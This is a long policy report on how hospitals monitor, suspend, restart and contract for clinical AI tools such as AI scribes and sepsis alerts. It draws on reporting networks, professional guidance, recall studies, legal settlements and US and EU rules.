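AI tools add further obstacles to incident reporting. A clinician may not know that a tool wrote the faulty sentence. If she has already signed the note, reporting the tool's error means reporting her own oversight too. If she corrects the draft before signing, she may think there is nothing to report, even though a colleague could miss the same mistake.

The Swiss researchers suggest a reporting button inside the patient record that captures a screenshot and technical details. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted something similar in their reading software, because clinicians are the first to notice recurring errors. The hospital should also tell staff what it did about their reports, or staff will stop sending them.

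Even a good incident-reporting system can't measure how often a tool fails. At a serious-error rate of 2%, about 87 uncorrected faulty notes would enter the example hospital's records in a month. Three incident reports in that month could mean three faulty notes or 87. A rise in reports might also mean that a new button has made reporting easier.

### ECRI's reporting network

Pooling reports from several hospitals might reveal a pattern in faults that each hospital may see only once. In August 2026 ECRI, the patient safety nonprofit, added a pathway for AI errors to its Problem Reporting Network, a free and confidential service that has collected reports of faulty medical devices since 1972. Clinicians and hospitals can report wrong outputs and unsafe behaviour, including errors caught before they reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found. If it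 identifies a hazard, it informs the manufacturer and may warn other hospitals.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are shares of respondents, so they don't show how often the tools fail. The share who were unsure may be the most useful result, because people can't report errors they don't recognise.

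Reporting to the network is voluntary, so ECRI learns only about errors that someone noticed and chose to report. It also doesn't know how many times hospitals used the tool. ECRI can warn a hospital about a tool but can't make the hospital stop using it.

### The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance

In March 2026, the Royal College of Radiologists issued guidance for British radiology and cancer departments on monitoring AI tools for medical images. It excludes language model tools such as scribes. Under the guidance, departments first list their tools, then decide what to monitor, collect the data and act on problems. They monitor whether staff use each tool as intended, whether it processes every relevant scan promptly and whether its findings are accurate. One named person is responsible for the monitoring and reports regularly to the clinical director.

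The law requires the list for tools that interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays. The list has to include the company, the product, the current software version, and the years in which the department installed the tool and that version. A year is too imprecise for investigating incidents, since a vendor might release several versions in that time, so a department should record the exact date and time of each update.

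The college tells departments to report incidents, including events that almost caused an injury, through their hospital's own system and to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, whether or not the vendor is involved. It also encourages departments to share their findings, and its public register helps them find other hospitals with the same tool.

One example in the guidance is a tool that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. If the rate at which the tool and the radiologists disagree rises from 3% to 8% between two audits, the department might review the affected cases and monitor the tool more closely until it finds the cause. Whether that is the right response depends on the size of the audits. With 100 X-rays in each, disagreements rise from three to eight, which could easily be chance. With 400 in each, they rise from 12 to 32, which is very unlikely to be chance.

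The guidance leaves sample sizes and thresholds to each department. It mentions temporary suspension as one possible response to worse results, but doesn't say who should have the power to order it.

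## Who can switch the tool off, and how it is done safely

When a tool passes its stop limit, someone needs the authority to suspend it and a practical way to do so. *AI Governance in Health Systems* (Parker, Economou and Silcox) reports that US health systems assign that authority differently. In some, the person whose budget pays for the tool decides whether to introduce or withdraw it. In others, the review group decides, or senior executives do after hearing the group's advice.

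### Three ways to assign the authority

| Arrangement | Main strength | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A committee advises the person who decides | Many kinds of expertise | The person who decides can ignore it |
| No tool can launch without a committee's approval | Bad tools can be blocked early | An approved tool keeps running until the committee next meets |
| A named clinical owner can suspend the tool at once | Speed | The owner may be away, attached to the tool or afraid to act |

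According to Parker and colleagues, when an advisory committee recommends against a tool that decision-makers consider a high priority, the decision-makers may ask the committee to help find ways to reduce the risks. That is reasonable if the risks can be reduced, but the committee is then discussing how to use the tool instead of whether to use it. *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), a panel summary from the American Hospital Association, the trade body for US hospitals, concludes that "governance that can't say no isn't governance" and that oversight groups have to meet often enough to keep up with AI.

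A committee whose approval is compulsory has real power over the launch, but much less afterwards. Suppose the example hospital's scribe jumps to a serious-error rate of 5%. Of the week's 2,000 drafts, 100 would have a serious error, and clinicians would correct half of them. The other 50 would enter patients' records, compared with 20 if clinicians wrote the notes themselves, so each week of delay adds about 30 faulty notes:

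| Who decides | Average wait | Extra faulty notes during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical owner, within a day | 1 day | 4 |
| Committee that meets monthly | 2 weeks | 60 |
| Committee that meets quarterly | 6.5 weeks | 195 |

The committee can limit this problem by approving tools for a fixed period, such as six months. If the committee does not renew an approval, the tool is switched off.

Committees also come under pressure from a tool's sponsor, the executive who championed it. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends that, if possible, the team overseeing a tool share no members with the team deploying it.

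A clinical owner is the named person answerable for a tool's safe use at a hospital. Duke Health in North Carolina gives every AI tool a clinical owner and a model owner, who handles the technical side. A clinical owner can act within hours, but may also have argued for buying the tool. Joyce and colleagues note that deployment teams commonly include the tool's "champion". They also advise hospitals to reassign responsibility when people change jobs, because otherwise a tool's owner may be someone who has left.

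An owner needs backing, because one who expects to lose her job for stopping a tool is unlikely to stop it. Traci Tamiko Eto joined the Mayo Clinic in 2023 to help build safeguards for its AI. In July 2026 she sued Mayo, alleging that it demoted and then fired her for raising concerns. She claims that the team behind a digital assistant called MAYA deleted unfavourable results, according to MPR News' *Lawsuit alleges Mayo Clinic cuts corners with AI* (2026). Ten whistleblower reports raised similar concerns, including an allegation that investigators tried to disguise a 67% error rate. Mayo says it is committed to responsible AI, and no court has tested the claims, according to The Next Web's *Medical AI was meant to help*.

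A hospital can combine the arrangements so that stopping a tool is easier than restarting it:

- The clinical owner, her deputy and the patient safety lead can each suspend the tool alone, at any hour.
- The committee meets within a few days of a suspension, and nobody can restart the tool without its approval.
- An executive who overrules the committee has to sign the reasons, which go to the hospital's board.
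- Nobody faces a penalty for a suspension made in good faith, even if it proves unnecessary.

In *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, Ngwu (2026) similarly proposes a named clinical owner alongside an oversight body, with authority to restrict, pause or withdraw a tool. Ngwu considers explicit ownership and the authority to stop use essential for hospitals of any size. However, this is one doctor's proposal, and no one has tested whether hospitals that follow it stop bad tools sooner.

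### Automatic suspension, and a default that stops the tool

A hospital also has to choose whether reaching a stop limit suspends the tool automatically or only requires someone to decide what to do. Automatic suspension works best for faults that software can detect without judgement, such as a missing data feed or a version number that the hospital hasn't approved. It also works at night, and nobody can prevent it by arguing against it.

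For other limits, a number can be misleading. If treatment prevents the outcome a risk score predicted, the warning looks false, and an automatic rule could switch off the score for that reason. A reviewer can spot this mistake, but can also keep waiting for another week of data, because the tool stays on until the reviewer acts.

A useful compromise is that the tool stops unless a named person signs a reason for it to continue. Suppose the scribe's chart reaches the stop line on Tuesday afternoon. The clinical owner has until noon on Wednesday to sign, and if she is ill or undecided, the scribe is switched off. An acceptable reason might be that all the recent errors came from one clinic, where the scribe is already off. A vendor's promise to fix the problem soon would not be enough. Her signed reason goes to the patient safety office and keeps the scribe running for a week, and only the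 committee can extend that period. The rule does not apply to events that require an immediate stop, such as one patient's conversation appearing in another's record.

The main objection to this default is that it will sometimes stop a good tool. By the earlier estimate, the hospital's chart would trigger such a stop about once every three and a half years. If the scribe's error rate is still 0.5%, a two-week suspension would add about 30 faulty notes, because clinicians make serious errors more often when working alone. Leaving a scribe with a 5% error rate on for one extra week would add about as many.

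### What clinical trials do

Clinical trials have long used data monitoring committees to help decide when to stop. These are groups of experts who review a trial's results while the trial is still running. A committee typically includes doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician. The trial's sponsor, usually a drug company or research institution, appoints the members, but they work independently of it.

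In many trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the new treatment. During the trial, the data monitoring committee is generally the only body that can see both safety and efficacy data by treatment group, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA issues draft guidance on use of data monitoring committees*. A separate steering committee often helps to run the trial. Under the FDA's draft guidance, the steering committee should never see outcomes by treatment group and should meet the monitoring committee only in open sessions, according to Clinical Leader (2024). Otherwise, people with a stake in the trial could change how they run it because of early results.

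Before the trial starts, the sponsor and the committee agree on stopping guidelines, which are statistical limits much like those for the scribe. The limits are often strict about stopping early because a treatment appears to work. One common rule requires a p-value below 0.001, meaning that a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur in fewer than one in a thousand trials if the treatments were equally good. The committee still has to use judgement, since a drug that causes more bleeding may also prevent more deaths. King & Spalding points out that the FDA now emphasizes weighing safety against efficacy more than it did in 2006. FDA Law Blog notes that having a committee may let a sponsor continue a trial that might otherwise have ended.

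A data monitoring committee can usually only recommend that the sponsor continue, change or end a trial, and the sponsor decides. The FDA requires a committee only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA releases guidance on data monitoring committees for clinical trial management* (2024). The agency's broader advice, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), is a non-binding draft.

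A sponsor still has strong reasons to follow the committee's recommendation. If it continued a trial against that advice, it would have to justify the decision to ethics boards and to the regulator whose approval it wants. A hospital executive who ignores an AI committee may not have to justify that decision to anyone.

Some features of these committees suit AI tools better than others:

| Trial committee | AI tool in a hospital |
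|---|---|
| Members are independent of the sponsor | Nobody from the vendor or the deployment team should vote |
| Limits exist before the results do | The same rule works |
| Members compare two groups of patients | There is usually no comparison group, so the hospital needs a human baseline |
| The treatment normally stays the same | The tool may change with any update |
| Meetings are often months apart | Someone has to be able to act between meetings |
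| The committee recommends | Advice alone is too weak unless someone has to answer for rejecting it |

Hospitals could also separate the people who classify outcomes from those who monitor the results, as clinical trials do. Clinical Leader explains that a monitoring committee shouldn't judge whether a particular patient had an outcome such as a heart attack, because it may already know which treatment is doing better. For the same reason, the clinicians who grade a scribe's drafts shouldn't see the running score. If they knew that one more serious error would suspend the scribe, they might grade the next draft differently.

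### Switching the tool off

The hospital should find out before launch who can switch the tool off. If the tool runs on the hospital's own computers, its technical staff can do it. If it runs on the vendor's, the hospital may still be able to remove the tool's button from the record system, disable logins or block the connection. The hospital cannot rely on a vendor helpline that closes at weekends. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that some health systems, including Parkview Health, now design a way to switch off an AI tool before launching it. The hospital should also rehearse the switch-off, because it may not work when first tried.

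Hiding a tool's output is often better than shutting the tool down. A risk score that keeps running in silent mode doesn't affect patients, and the data it produces can help investigators find the fault.

Sometimes only part of a tool needs to stop. In the earlier example of a clinic with a faulty microphone, about 10 of that clinic's drafts had serious errors each week, roughly as many as at all the other clinics combined, so suspending the scribe there would roughly halve the hospital's total. The hospital could also suspend one use, such as drafting medication lists, or return to an older version. In their 2026 study of Epic's second sepsis model, Wong and colleagues recommended strategies for silencing some alerts. Partial suspension is safe only if the hospital has evidence that the fault is confined to that part. Otherwise, the hospital should turn off the whole tool while it investigates.

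Staff then need another way to do the work, which Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to plan before deployment. By the earlier estimate, suspending the scribe adds 67 hours of work a week across the hospital. The plan might be to book fewer appointments or go back to dictation, but someone has to agree to it and budget for it in advance.

Clinicians need to know that the tool is off, when it was switched off and what to do instead. This matters most for a tool that warns of danger. If a hospital turns off sepsis alerts without telling ward staff, a nurse may assume that a patient with no alert is safe. A notice on the screen where the alert used to appear is harder to miss than an email.

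### Patients already affected

Suspending the tool doesn't correct the notes it has already written. To correct them, the hospital first has to estimate when the problem began, which will be earlier than the alarm. For a CUSUM chart, the last date the score was zero is a reasonable estimate. The date of the tool's last update is another candidate.

A specific fault is the easiest to trace. If an update made the scribe drop allergies, software can compare every note since the update with the allergies already in each patient's chart, and clinicians can check the mismatches. A general rise in errors is much harder to trace. If the rate rises to 2%, the scribe will have drafted about 6,000 notes before the hospital suspends it, and about 60 of them will contain uncorrected serious errors. Checking all 6,000 against the recordings would take 1,000 hours, at ten minutes each.

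Few hospitals have the resources to do that, so reviewers have to start with the notes most likely to cause harm, such as those that changed a medicine or arranged urgent follow-up. The hospital can mark the rest as unverified so that the next clinician to see the patient knows to check them. It should tell patients if an error affected their care and send corrections to any other clinic that received a faulty note.

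### Conditions for restarting

The hospital should write the conditions for restarting before it needs them, when nobody is impatient to get the tool back. For the scribe, they could be:

1. Investigators have found the cause, reproduced the error on saved cases and shown that the repair prevents it.
2. The repaired version passes the fixed set of reference cases.
3. It passes a new sequential test in silent mode, while clinicians write their own notes.
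4. The clinical owner and the committee both sign.
5. The scribe returns to a few clinics first, with heavier checking and its chart reset to zero.

The sequential test takes about 40 hours of reviewing on average. Six reviewers could finish it in a day, so these conditions don't have to keep a repaired tool switched off for months.

Investigators may find no cause, because a good scribe will occasionally reach the stop line by chance. In that case, the hospital can rely on the new sequential test and check more drafts for a while after the restart. It should also set a deadline for meeting the conditions, perhaps three months after the suspension, and withdraw the tool permanently if it misses that deadline. Otherwise the hospital may keep paying for a tool that nobody is trying to repair.

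### When stopping does harm

Whether stopping a tool helps patients depends on how well the hospital works without it. The table compares uncorrected faulty notes per week with the scribe, assuming that clinicians fix half of its serious errors, and without it:

| Scribe's serious-error rate | With the scribe | Without it, if clinicians' own rate is 1% | Without it, if their rate has risen to 2% |
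|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| 2% | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 4% | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 40 |

If clinicians have lost practice and their own error rate has doubled, stopping the scribe reduces the number of faulty notes only if its error rate exceeds 4%. Stopping a tool can therefore become harder to justify even though the tool has not improved. Clinicians who are out of practice may also correct fewer of the scribe's errors, which would make it more dangerous.

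According to *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026), hospitals have begun adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. One simple safeguard would be for each clinic to work without the scribe for a week every few months. This would keep clinicians in practice, test the substitute workflow, and give the hospital an up-to-date human error rate to compare with the scribe's.

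Dismissed staff are harder to replace than skills that have lapsed from lack of practice. The New York State Nurses Association says that Montefiore hospital in the Bronx laid off a dozen nurses and replaced them with AI software, The Next Web reports. The nurses read patients' charts and argued with insurers over coverage. Montefiore calls the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading" and says the change concerns nonclinical paperwork. In general, a hospital that has dismissed the people who did a job can't quickly go back to the old way of doing it. Hospitals should therefore keep some of these staff at least until the tool has been in use for a full year.

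Contracts can also be an obstacle to switching a tool off. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems can’t easily ‘turn off’ gen AI after production*, Umberto Tachinardi, chief health digital officer of UC Health in Cincinnati, says hospitals can exit a pilot but things "change dramatically" once a tool is in regular use, citing the cost and the liability for data. A hospital can reduce the financial problem by negotiating a right to suspend payment whenever it suspends the tool for safety.

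Stopping some tools suddenly could be more dangerous than running them for a few more hours. A hospital that relies on an AI tool to decide which head scans a radiologist reads first may need time to bring in more radiologists before switching it off. Until then, the tool can stay on only if someone checks every scan it ranks as low priority.

### Michigan's pause of sepsis alerts

The best-documented suspension is from April 2020, when the University of Michigan paused alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model, three to four weeks after its hospital admitted its first patient with COVID-19. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee, says in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses had reported a rise in alerts to a level that "felt untenable".

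Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later measured the change in alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of inpatients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

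It is less clear whether the model had become less accurate. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter that Singh co-wrote, calls the alerts spurious and says that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy, but it notes that hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. Even correct alerts can overwhelm staff who are too busy to respond to them.

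The accounts also disagree about what the committee did. The letter says the committee decommissioned the model, while the study says the hospital paused the alerts. Neither gives conditions or a date for restarting.

The committee acted on nurses' reports, and neither account mentions a limit set in advance. A limit could have worked if the hospital had chosen the right measure. If the limit had been a 50% rise from the week of the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with alerts in the 24 hospitals' combined figures would have passed it two weeks after that case. The total number of alerts would have taken four weeks, because the number of patients had fallen.

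### Which tools hospitals have stopped, and why

More recent cases have had other causes:

| Deployer | Tool | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | Epic sepsis alerts | April 2020 | Too many alerts for nurses to handle |
| Monument Health, in South Dakota and Wyoming | OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' medical questions | Reported November 2026 | Patient privacy |
| Baptist Health | Virtual navigator for patients | Reported November 2026 | Low use or duplication |
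| Renown | Cameras that use AI to help prevent falls | Reported November 2026 | Low use or duplication |

*Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (ICT&health, 2026) reports that Monument blocked OpenEvidence because it discovered that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patients' records, not because the tool had given a wrong answer. Patrick Woodard, the chief information officer, then faced objections to the block. OpenEvidence is popular. Between January 2024 and June 2026, 952,008 US clinicians submitted 271 million queries to it, and some other hospitals are building such tools into their record systems.

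*8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026), which covers Baptist Health and Renown, describes health systems dropping tools that patients ignored or that Epic's products had made redundant.

Only one of the four cases in the table, Michigan's, concerned a tool's effect on clinical care, and even there nobody published an error rate that had exceeded a limit. The table leaves out pilots that hospitals refused before launch, such as a trial of Epic's scribe at Frimley Health in England, which Patient Safety Learning describes.

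Four cases are too few to estimate what share of suspensions are for patient safety. The public record is probably also biased, because executives can more comfortably admit to buying an unpopular tool than to using a dangerous one. A hospital can get a better answer about itself by listing every clinical AI tool it has suspended or withdrawn, with the date, the reason and who made the decision. According to Joseph (2026) in *Designing for Health*, Parkview already had a way to inventory, evaluate and retire its decision support tools, which it developed to deal with excessive alerts. If a hospital has used dozens of tools for years and has never withdrawn one for safety, its tools may all be safe, but someone should check whether its review could have stopped an unsafe one.

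## Consequences for vendors and hospitals when a tool fails

A stop limit is easier to ignore if ignoring it costs nothing. When the example hospital's scribe gets worse, patients bear the harm and the clinicians who signed the notes bear much of the blame, while the vendor may go on collecting its fee. Five levers can shift some of the cost to the vendor or the hospital:

| Lever | What triggers it | Who can use it | Use against clinical AI tools so far |
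|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Breach of an agreed term | The hospital | Little public record, because contracts are usually confidential |
| Consumer protection law | A misleading claim about the product | Mainly state attorneys general | Texas settled with a vendor in 2024 |
| Device regulation | A defect in software that counts as a medical device | The manufacturer or the regulator | At least 60 AI devices recalled in the US |
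| Malpractice and product liability | Injury to a patient | The patient | Few published court decisions |
| Accreditation | Failure to meet a standard | The accrediting body | No publicly known withdrawal over an AI tool |

### Contract terms

The contract is the only lever that a hospital can design for itself, and the only one that it can tie directly to its stop limit. Five clauses matter most:

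| Clause | Trigger | What the hospital gets | Weakness to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error guarantee | Serious errors above the stop limit | A breach that the other clauses can refer to | No definition of a serious error |
| Audit rights | A request, or an alarm on the chart | Logs, version history and the vendor's own test results | Rights that cover data security but not accuracy |
| Refund | A confirmed breach | Fees back, and ideally the cost of checking old notes | A refund too small for the vendor to notice |
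| Termination | A second breach, or a missed deadline for repair | An exit without paying the remaining fees | A vendor can "cure" the breach by promising a fix |
| Indemnity | A patient's claim | The vendor pays damages and legal costs | An exception for errors that a clinician should have caught |

An error guarantee has to use the same definitions as the hospital's limits, including the unit, the reference standard and who does the grading. A promise of "99% accuracy" guarantees almost nothing, because the vendor can measure accuracy per sentence rather than per draft. The vendor will reasonably object that it doesn't control the hospital's microphones or settings. One answer is to have an independent clinician regrade the disputed drafts within, say, ten days, while the tool stays off.

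The guarantee also has to allow for false alarms. By the earlier estimate, the hospital's chart would lead it to suspend a good scribe about once every three and a half years. Demanding a refund each time would be harsh, so an alarm could suspend payment, and the vendor would owe a refund only if a fresh random sample confirmed the problem.

Refunds alone are a weak incentive. Suppose the scribe costs $1 a note, or $104,000 a year, and a clinician's hour costs $100. If the serious-error rate jumps to 2% and the hospital takes three weeks to suspend the tool, a full refund for that period would be $6,000. Checking the 6,000 notes from those weeks would take 1,000 hours and cost $100,000. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, that would leave only $4,000 for any patient who was harmed. A hospital should therefore ask for a higher cap on patients' claims, or no cap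 at all.

The exception in the last row of the table can make an indemnity worthless. A clinician signs every note, so the vendor can always argue that she should have caught the error. A fairer clause would have the vendor pay a fixed share of the cost whenever the error was in the original draft.

Published guidance says little about contract clauses on accuracy. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, issued by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) in September 2025, advises hospitals to reserve the right to audit vendors and impose penalties in agreements on the use of patient data. For monitoring, it advises hospitals only to discuss who is responsible during contract negotiations.

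Hospitals should also refuse clauses that stop them from telling others about errors. US law bars developers of certified health records software from restricting most communication about safety, but a company that sells only an AI scribe may not hold that certification.

A small hospital may be unable to change a vendor's standard terms. A purchasing agency has more bargaining power. Supply Ontario, for example, awarded vendors points for accepting its standard contract, and it could have included an error guarantee in that contract.

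### Pieces Technologies and its advertised error rate

A state can act against a vendor for misleading sales claims even if the hospital's contract doesn't address them. The best-known case concerns Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises inpatients' charts and drafts clinical notes. It had supplied at least four Texas hospitals, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*.

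Pieces advertised that its software's rate of "critical" hallucinations was below 0.001% and its rate of "severe" ones was below 1 in 100,000, as Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports. The two limits are the same number. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. Published accounts of the case do not give an error rate measured by Paxton's office.

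By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the rate is below the advertised 1 per 100,000. At ten minutes per summary, this would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years for one full-time reviewer. The software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. Fewer than 54 of them would contain a severe hallucination at the advertised rate, compared with 5,400 at a rate of 0.1%. A hospital checking a few hundred summaries could not have told these two rates apart.

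The two sides settled on September 18, 2024, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Pieces signed an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a set of promises under the state's consumer protection law, which run for five years:

- If Pieces advertises a measure of accuracy, it must clearly explain what the measure means and how it calculated the result. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings.
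- It must not mislead customers about the accuracy, testing or reliability of its products.
- It must tell customers about the products' known limitations and about uses that could harm patients.
- It must answer the attorney general's requests for information about its compliance.

Pieces paid no fine. Healthcare Dive reported that the company denied wrongdoing and maintained that its error rate was accurate. No court examined the evidence, so it remains unknown whether the advertised rate was wrong or merely unproven.

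The state reached the settlement without a new AI law and without having to find an injured patient. But it acted on the vendor's claim about the tool, not on the tool's quality, so a vendor whose product makes many errors is safe from this kind of action if it publishes no error rate. Hospitals can close that gap by refusing to buy a tool unless the vendor states its error rate and how it was calculated.

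Large hospitals also depend on the attorney general to enforce the Texas statute. It lets consumers sue but excludes businesses with assets of $25 million or more, so a large hospital that believes a vendor misled it would have to sue for breach of contract or fraud.

### Recalls and the limits of device regulation

Device regulation has affected far more clinical AI tools than consumer protection law has. In a recall, the manufacturer corrects a device or removes it from use. The correction for software is often an update, so a hospital may never have to stop using the tool. Manufacturers start nearly all recalls. The FDA can order one if there is a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, but it rarely does.

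*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%) in a total of 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events. Of all 182 events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the share for 510(k) devices in general. When the study ended, 108 recalls (59%) were still unresolved, and 20 of these had been open for more than three years. A health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the numbers.

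The study also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. A newer analysis makes that link look weaker. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024, of which manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8%), typically about 15 months after authorisation. They then estimated the chance of recall for one typical kind of device, a radiology product that combines software and hardware and has no reported safety problems:

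| Clinical study of the device's performance | Devices | Recalled | Estimated chance of recall within a year, typical device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% |

In the raw counts, devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be on the recall list. Once Ren and colleagues allowed for other differences between devices, the gap shrank to about a third, and the uncertainty was large. For a typical device without a study, the chance of recall could be from 1.6% to 16.8%. Preferring a device with clinical evidence is still sensible, but these data don't show that the evidence prevents recalls.

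Some recalls have little to do with AI. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only products. Recalls are also an unreliable sign of which tools are failing. Ren and colleagues searched an FDA database and the websites of regulators in 18 European countries for problem reports, and found none for 22 of the 43 recalled devices.

The FDA has no such power over software that isn't a medical device. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from that definition if it does not analyse images or signals and clinicians can check the basis for its recommendations themselves. Under guidance revised in January 2026, the agency leaves more products alone, including some that give one recommendation instead of several options. AI scribes that only draft notes generally fall outside device regulation too, so a scribe that invents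 diagnoses may never appear in a recall database.

The FDA can approve a plan for future changes to AI that counts as a device. The manufacturer may then make those changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan needs one. If a device may have contributed to a patient's death, a US hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must also report serious injuries to the manufacturer. None of these rules sets an error rate at which a hospital must stop using a device.

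### Malpractice and product liability

A patient who sues for malpractice has to show that someone's negligence caused an injury, so a wrong note that harmed nobody gives her no claim. She may also never learn that software wrote the sentence that led to her injury.

The most likely defendants are the clinician who relied on the output and the hospital that employs her. A patient could also argue that the hospital was careless in choosing or monitoring the tool. The vendor is harder to sue successfully, because US courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and the vendor can point out that a trained professional decided whether to act on the output. FDA clearance gives the vendor less protection. The Supreme Court has blocked many state-law claims against devices that went through full premarket approval, but it has allowed most claims over devices cleared through the 510(k)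 route, which nearly all AI devices take.

The European Union has removed one of these obstacles by treating software, including AI, as a product in its revised Product Liability Directive. An injured patient can therefore seek compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

Liability also affects reviews because a hospital's monitoring records can become evidence. If the scribe's monitoring chart crossed the stop line in March and a wrong dose injured a patient in May, the chart would help the patient's lawyer. Not monitoring the scribe is riskier, even though it avoids creating this evidence, because the hospital would have to explain that decision in court and would probably have injured more patients in the meantime. The records help a hospital most if it acted on them.

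### The federal duty to discontinue

All five levers work after something has gone wrong. Some governments have also given the user a duty to stop using the tool. The clearest American example is memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office (OMB) in April 2025. It covers federal agencies, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, but not private hospitals.

The memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. AI used for diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment is presumed to be high-impact if its output plays that role. The agency must test the tool before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the impact assessment, and a named person must sign to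 accept the risk. Agencies had a year to document all of this. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

This is stronger than anything that binds a private US hospital, but it applies when a safeguard is missing, not when a tool performs badly. Suppose an agency tests a diagnostic tool properly, finds that it misses a fifth of cancers, documents the fact and signs the risk acceptance. The agency must also apply "appropriate mitigations", but the memorandum sets no level of error beyond which any mitigation would be inadequate, so the tool could stay in use.

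There are three exits from the duty:

- **Classification.** An official can decide that a use in a presumed category is not high-impact, with a written explanation to the chief AI officer. VA kept its chat tools out of the category altogether, as its inspector general found.
- **Pilots.** A pilot of "limited scale and duration" is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it. The memorandum gives no maximum size or length.
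- **Waivers.** The chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must renew it every year.

Agencies have to publish summaries of their waivers and classification decisions, which outsiders can then challenge. But the memorandum sets no penalty for an agency that keeps a non-compliant tool running. OMB can ask for evidence of compliance, and an inspector general can criticise the agency, as happened at VA.

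### The duty to suspend in the EU, and British rules

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring hospitals to act on a danger even if no one has been injured. Under Article 26, a hospital must monitor any high-risk AI system it uses. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and promptly inform the provider and the authorities. A hospital that breaks the rule could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though each country decides whether to fine public bodies.

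The duty does not apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the relevant part of the Act, chapter III, sections 1 to 3, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The new start dates are in European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026:

| Type of high-risk system | Medical example | Duty to suspend applies from |
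|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists itself | Triage of emergency patients | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products under other EU safety laws | Software that reads scans, if an outside body has to assess it as a medical device | August 2, 2028 |

The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late, and only one had appeared by October 2026. The duty to suspend could still change for medical devices before 2028, because the European Commission can now limit how the Act applies where a sector's own law already has equivalent requirements for AI, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Europe's existing device law already obliges manufacturers to act on safety problems. But even in 2028, the duty to suspend would not cover a scribe that is neither a medical device nor on the Act's own list.

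Even when it applies, Article 26 does not specify how many errors amount to a risk. A written stop limit makes it easier for a hospital to comply, because crossing the limit is an obvious reason to think the tool is dangerous. Without one, the hospital can keep convincing itself that it has no such reason.

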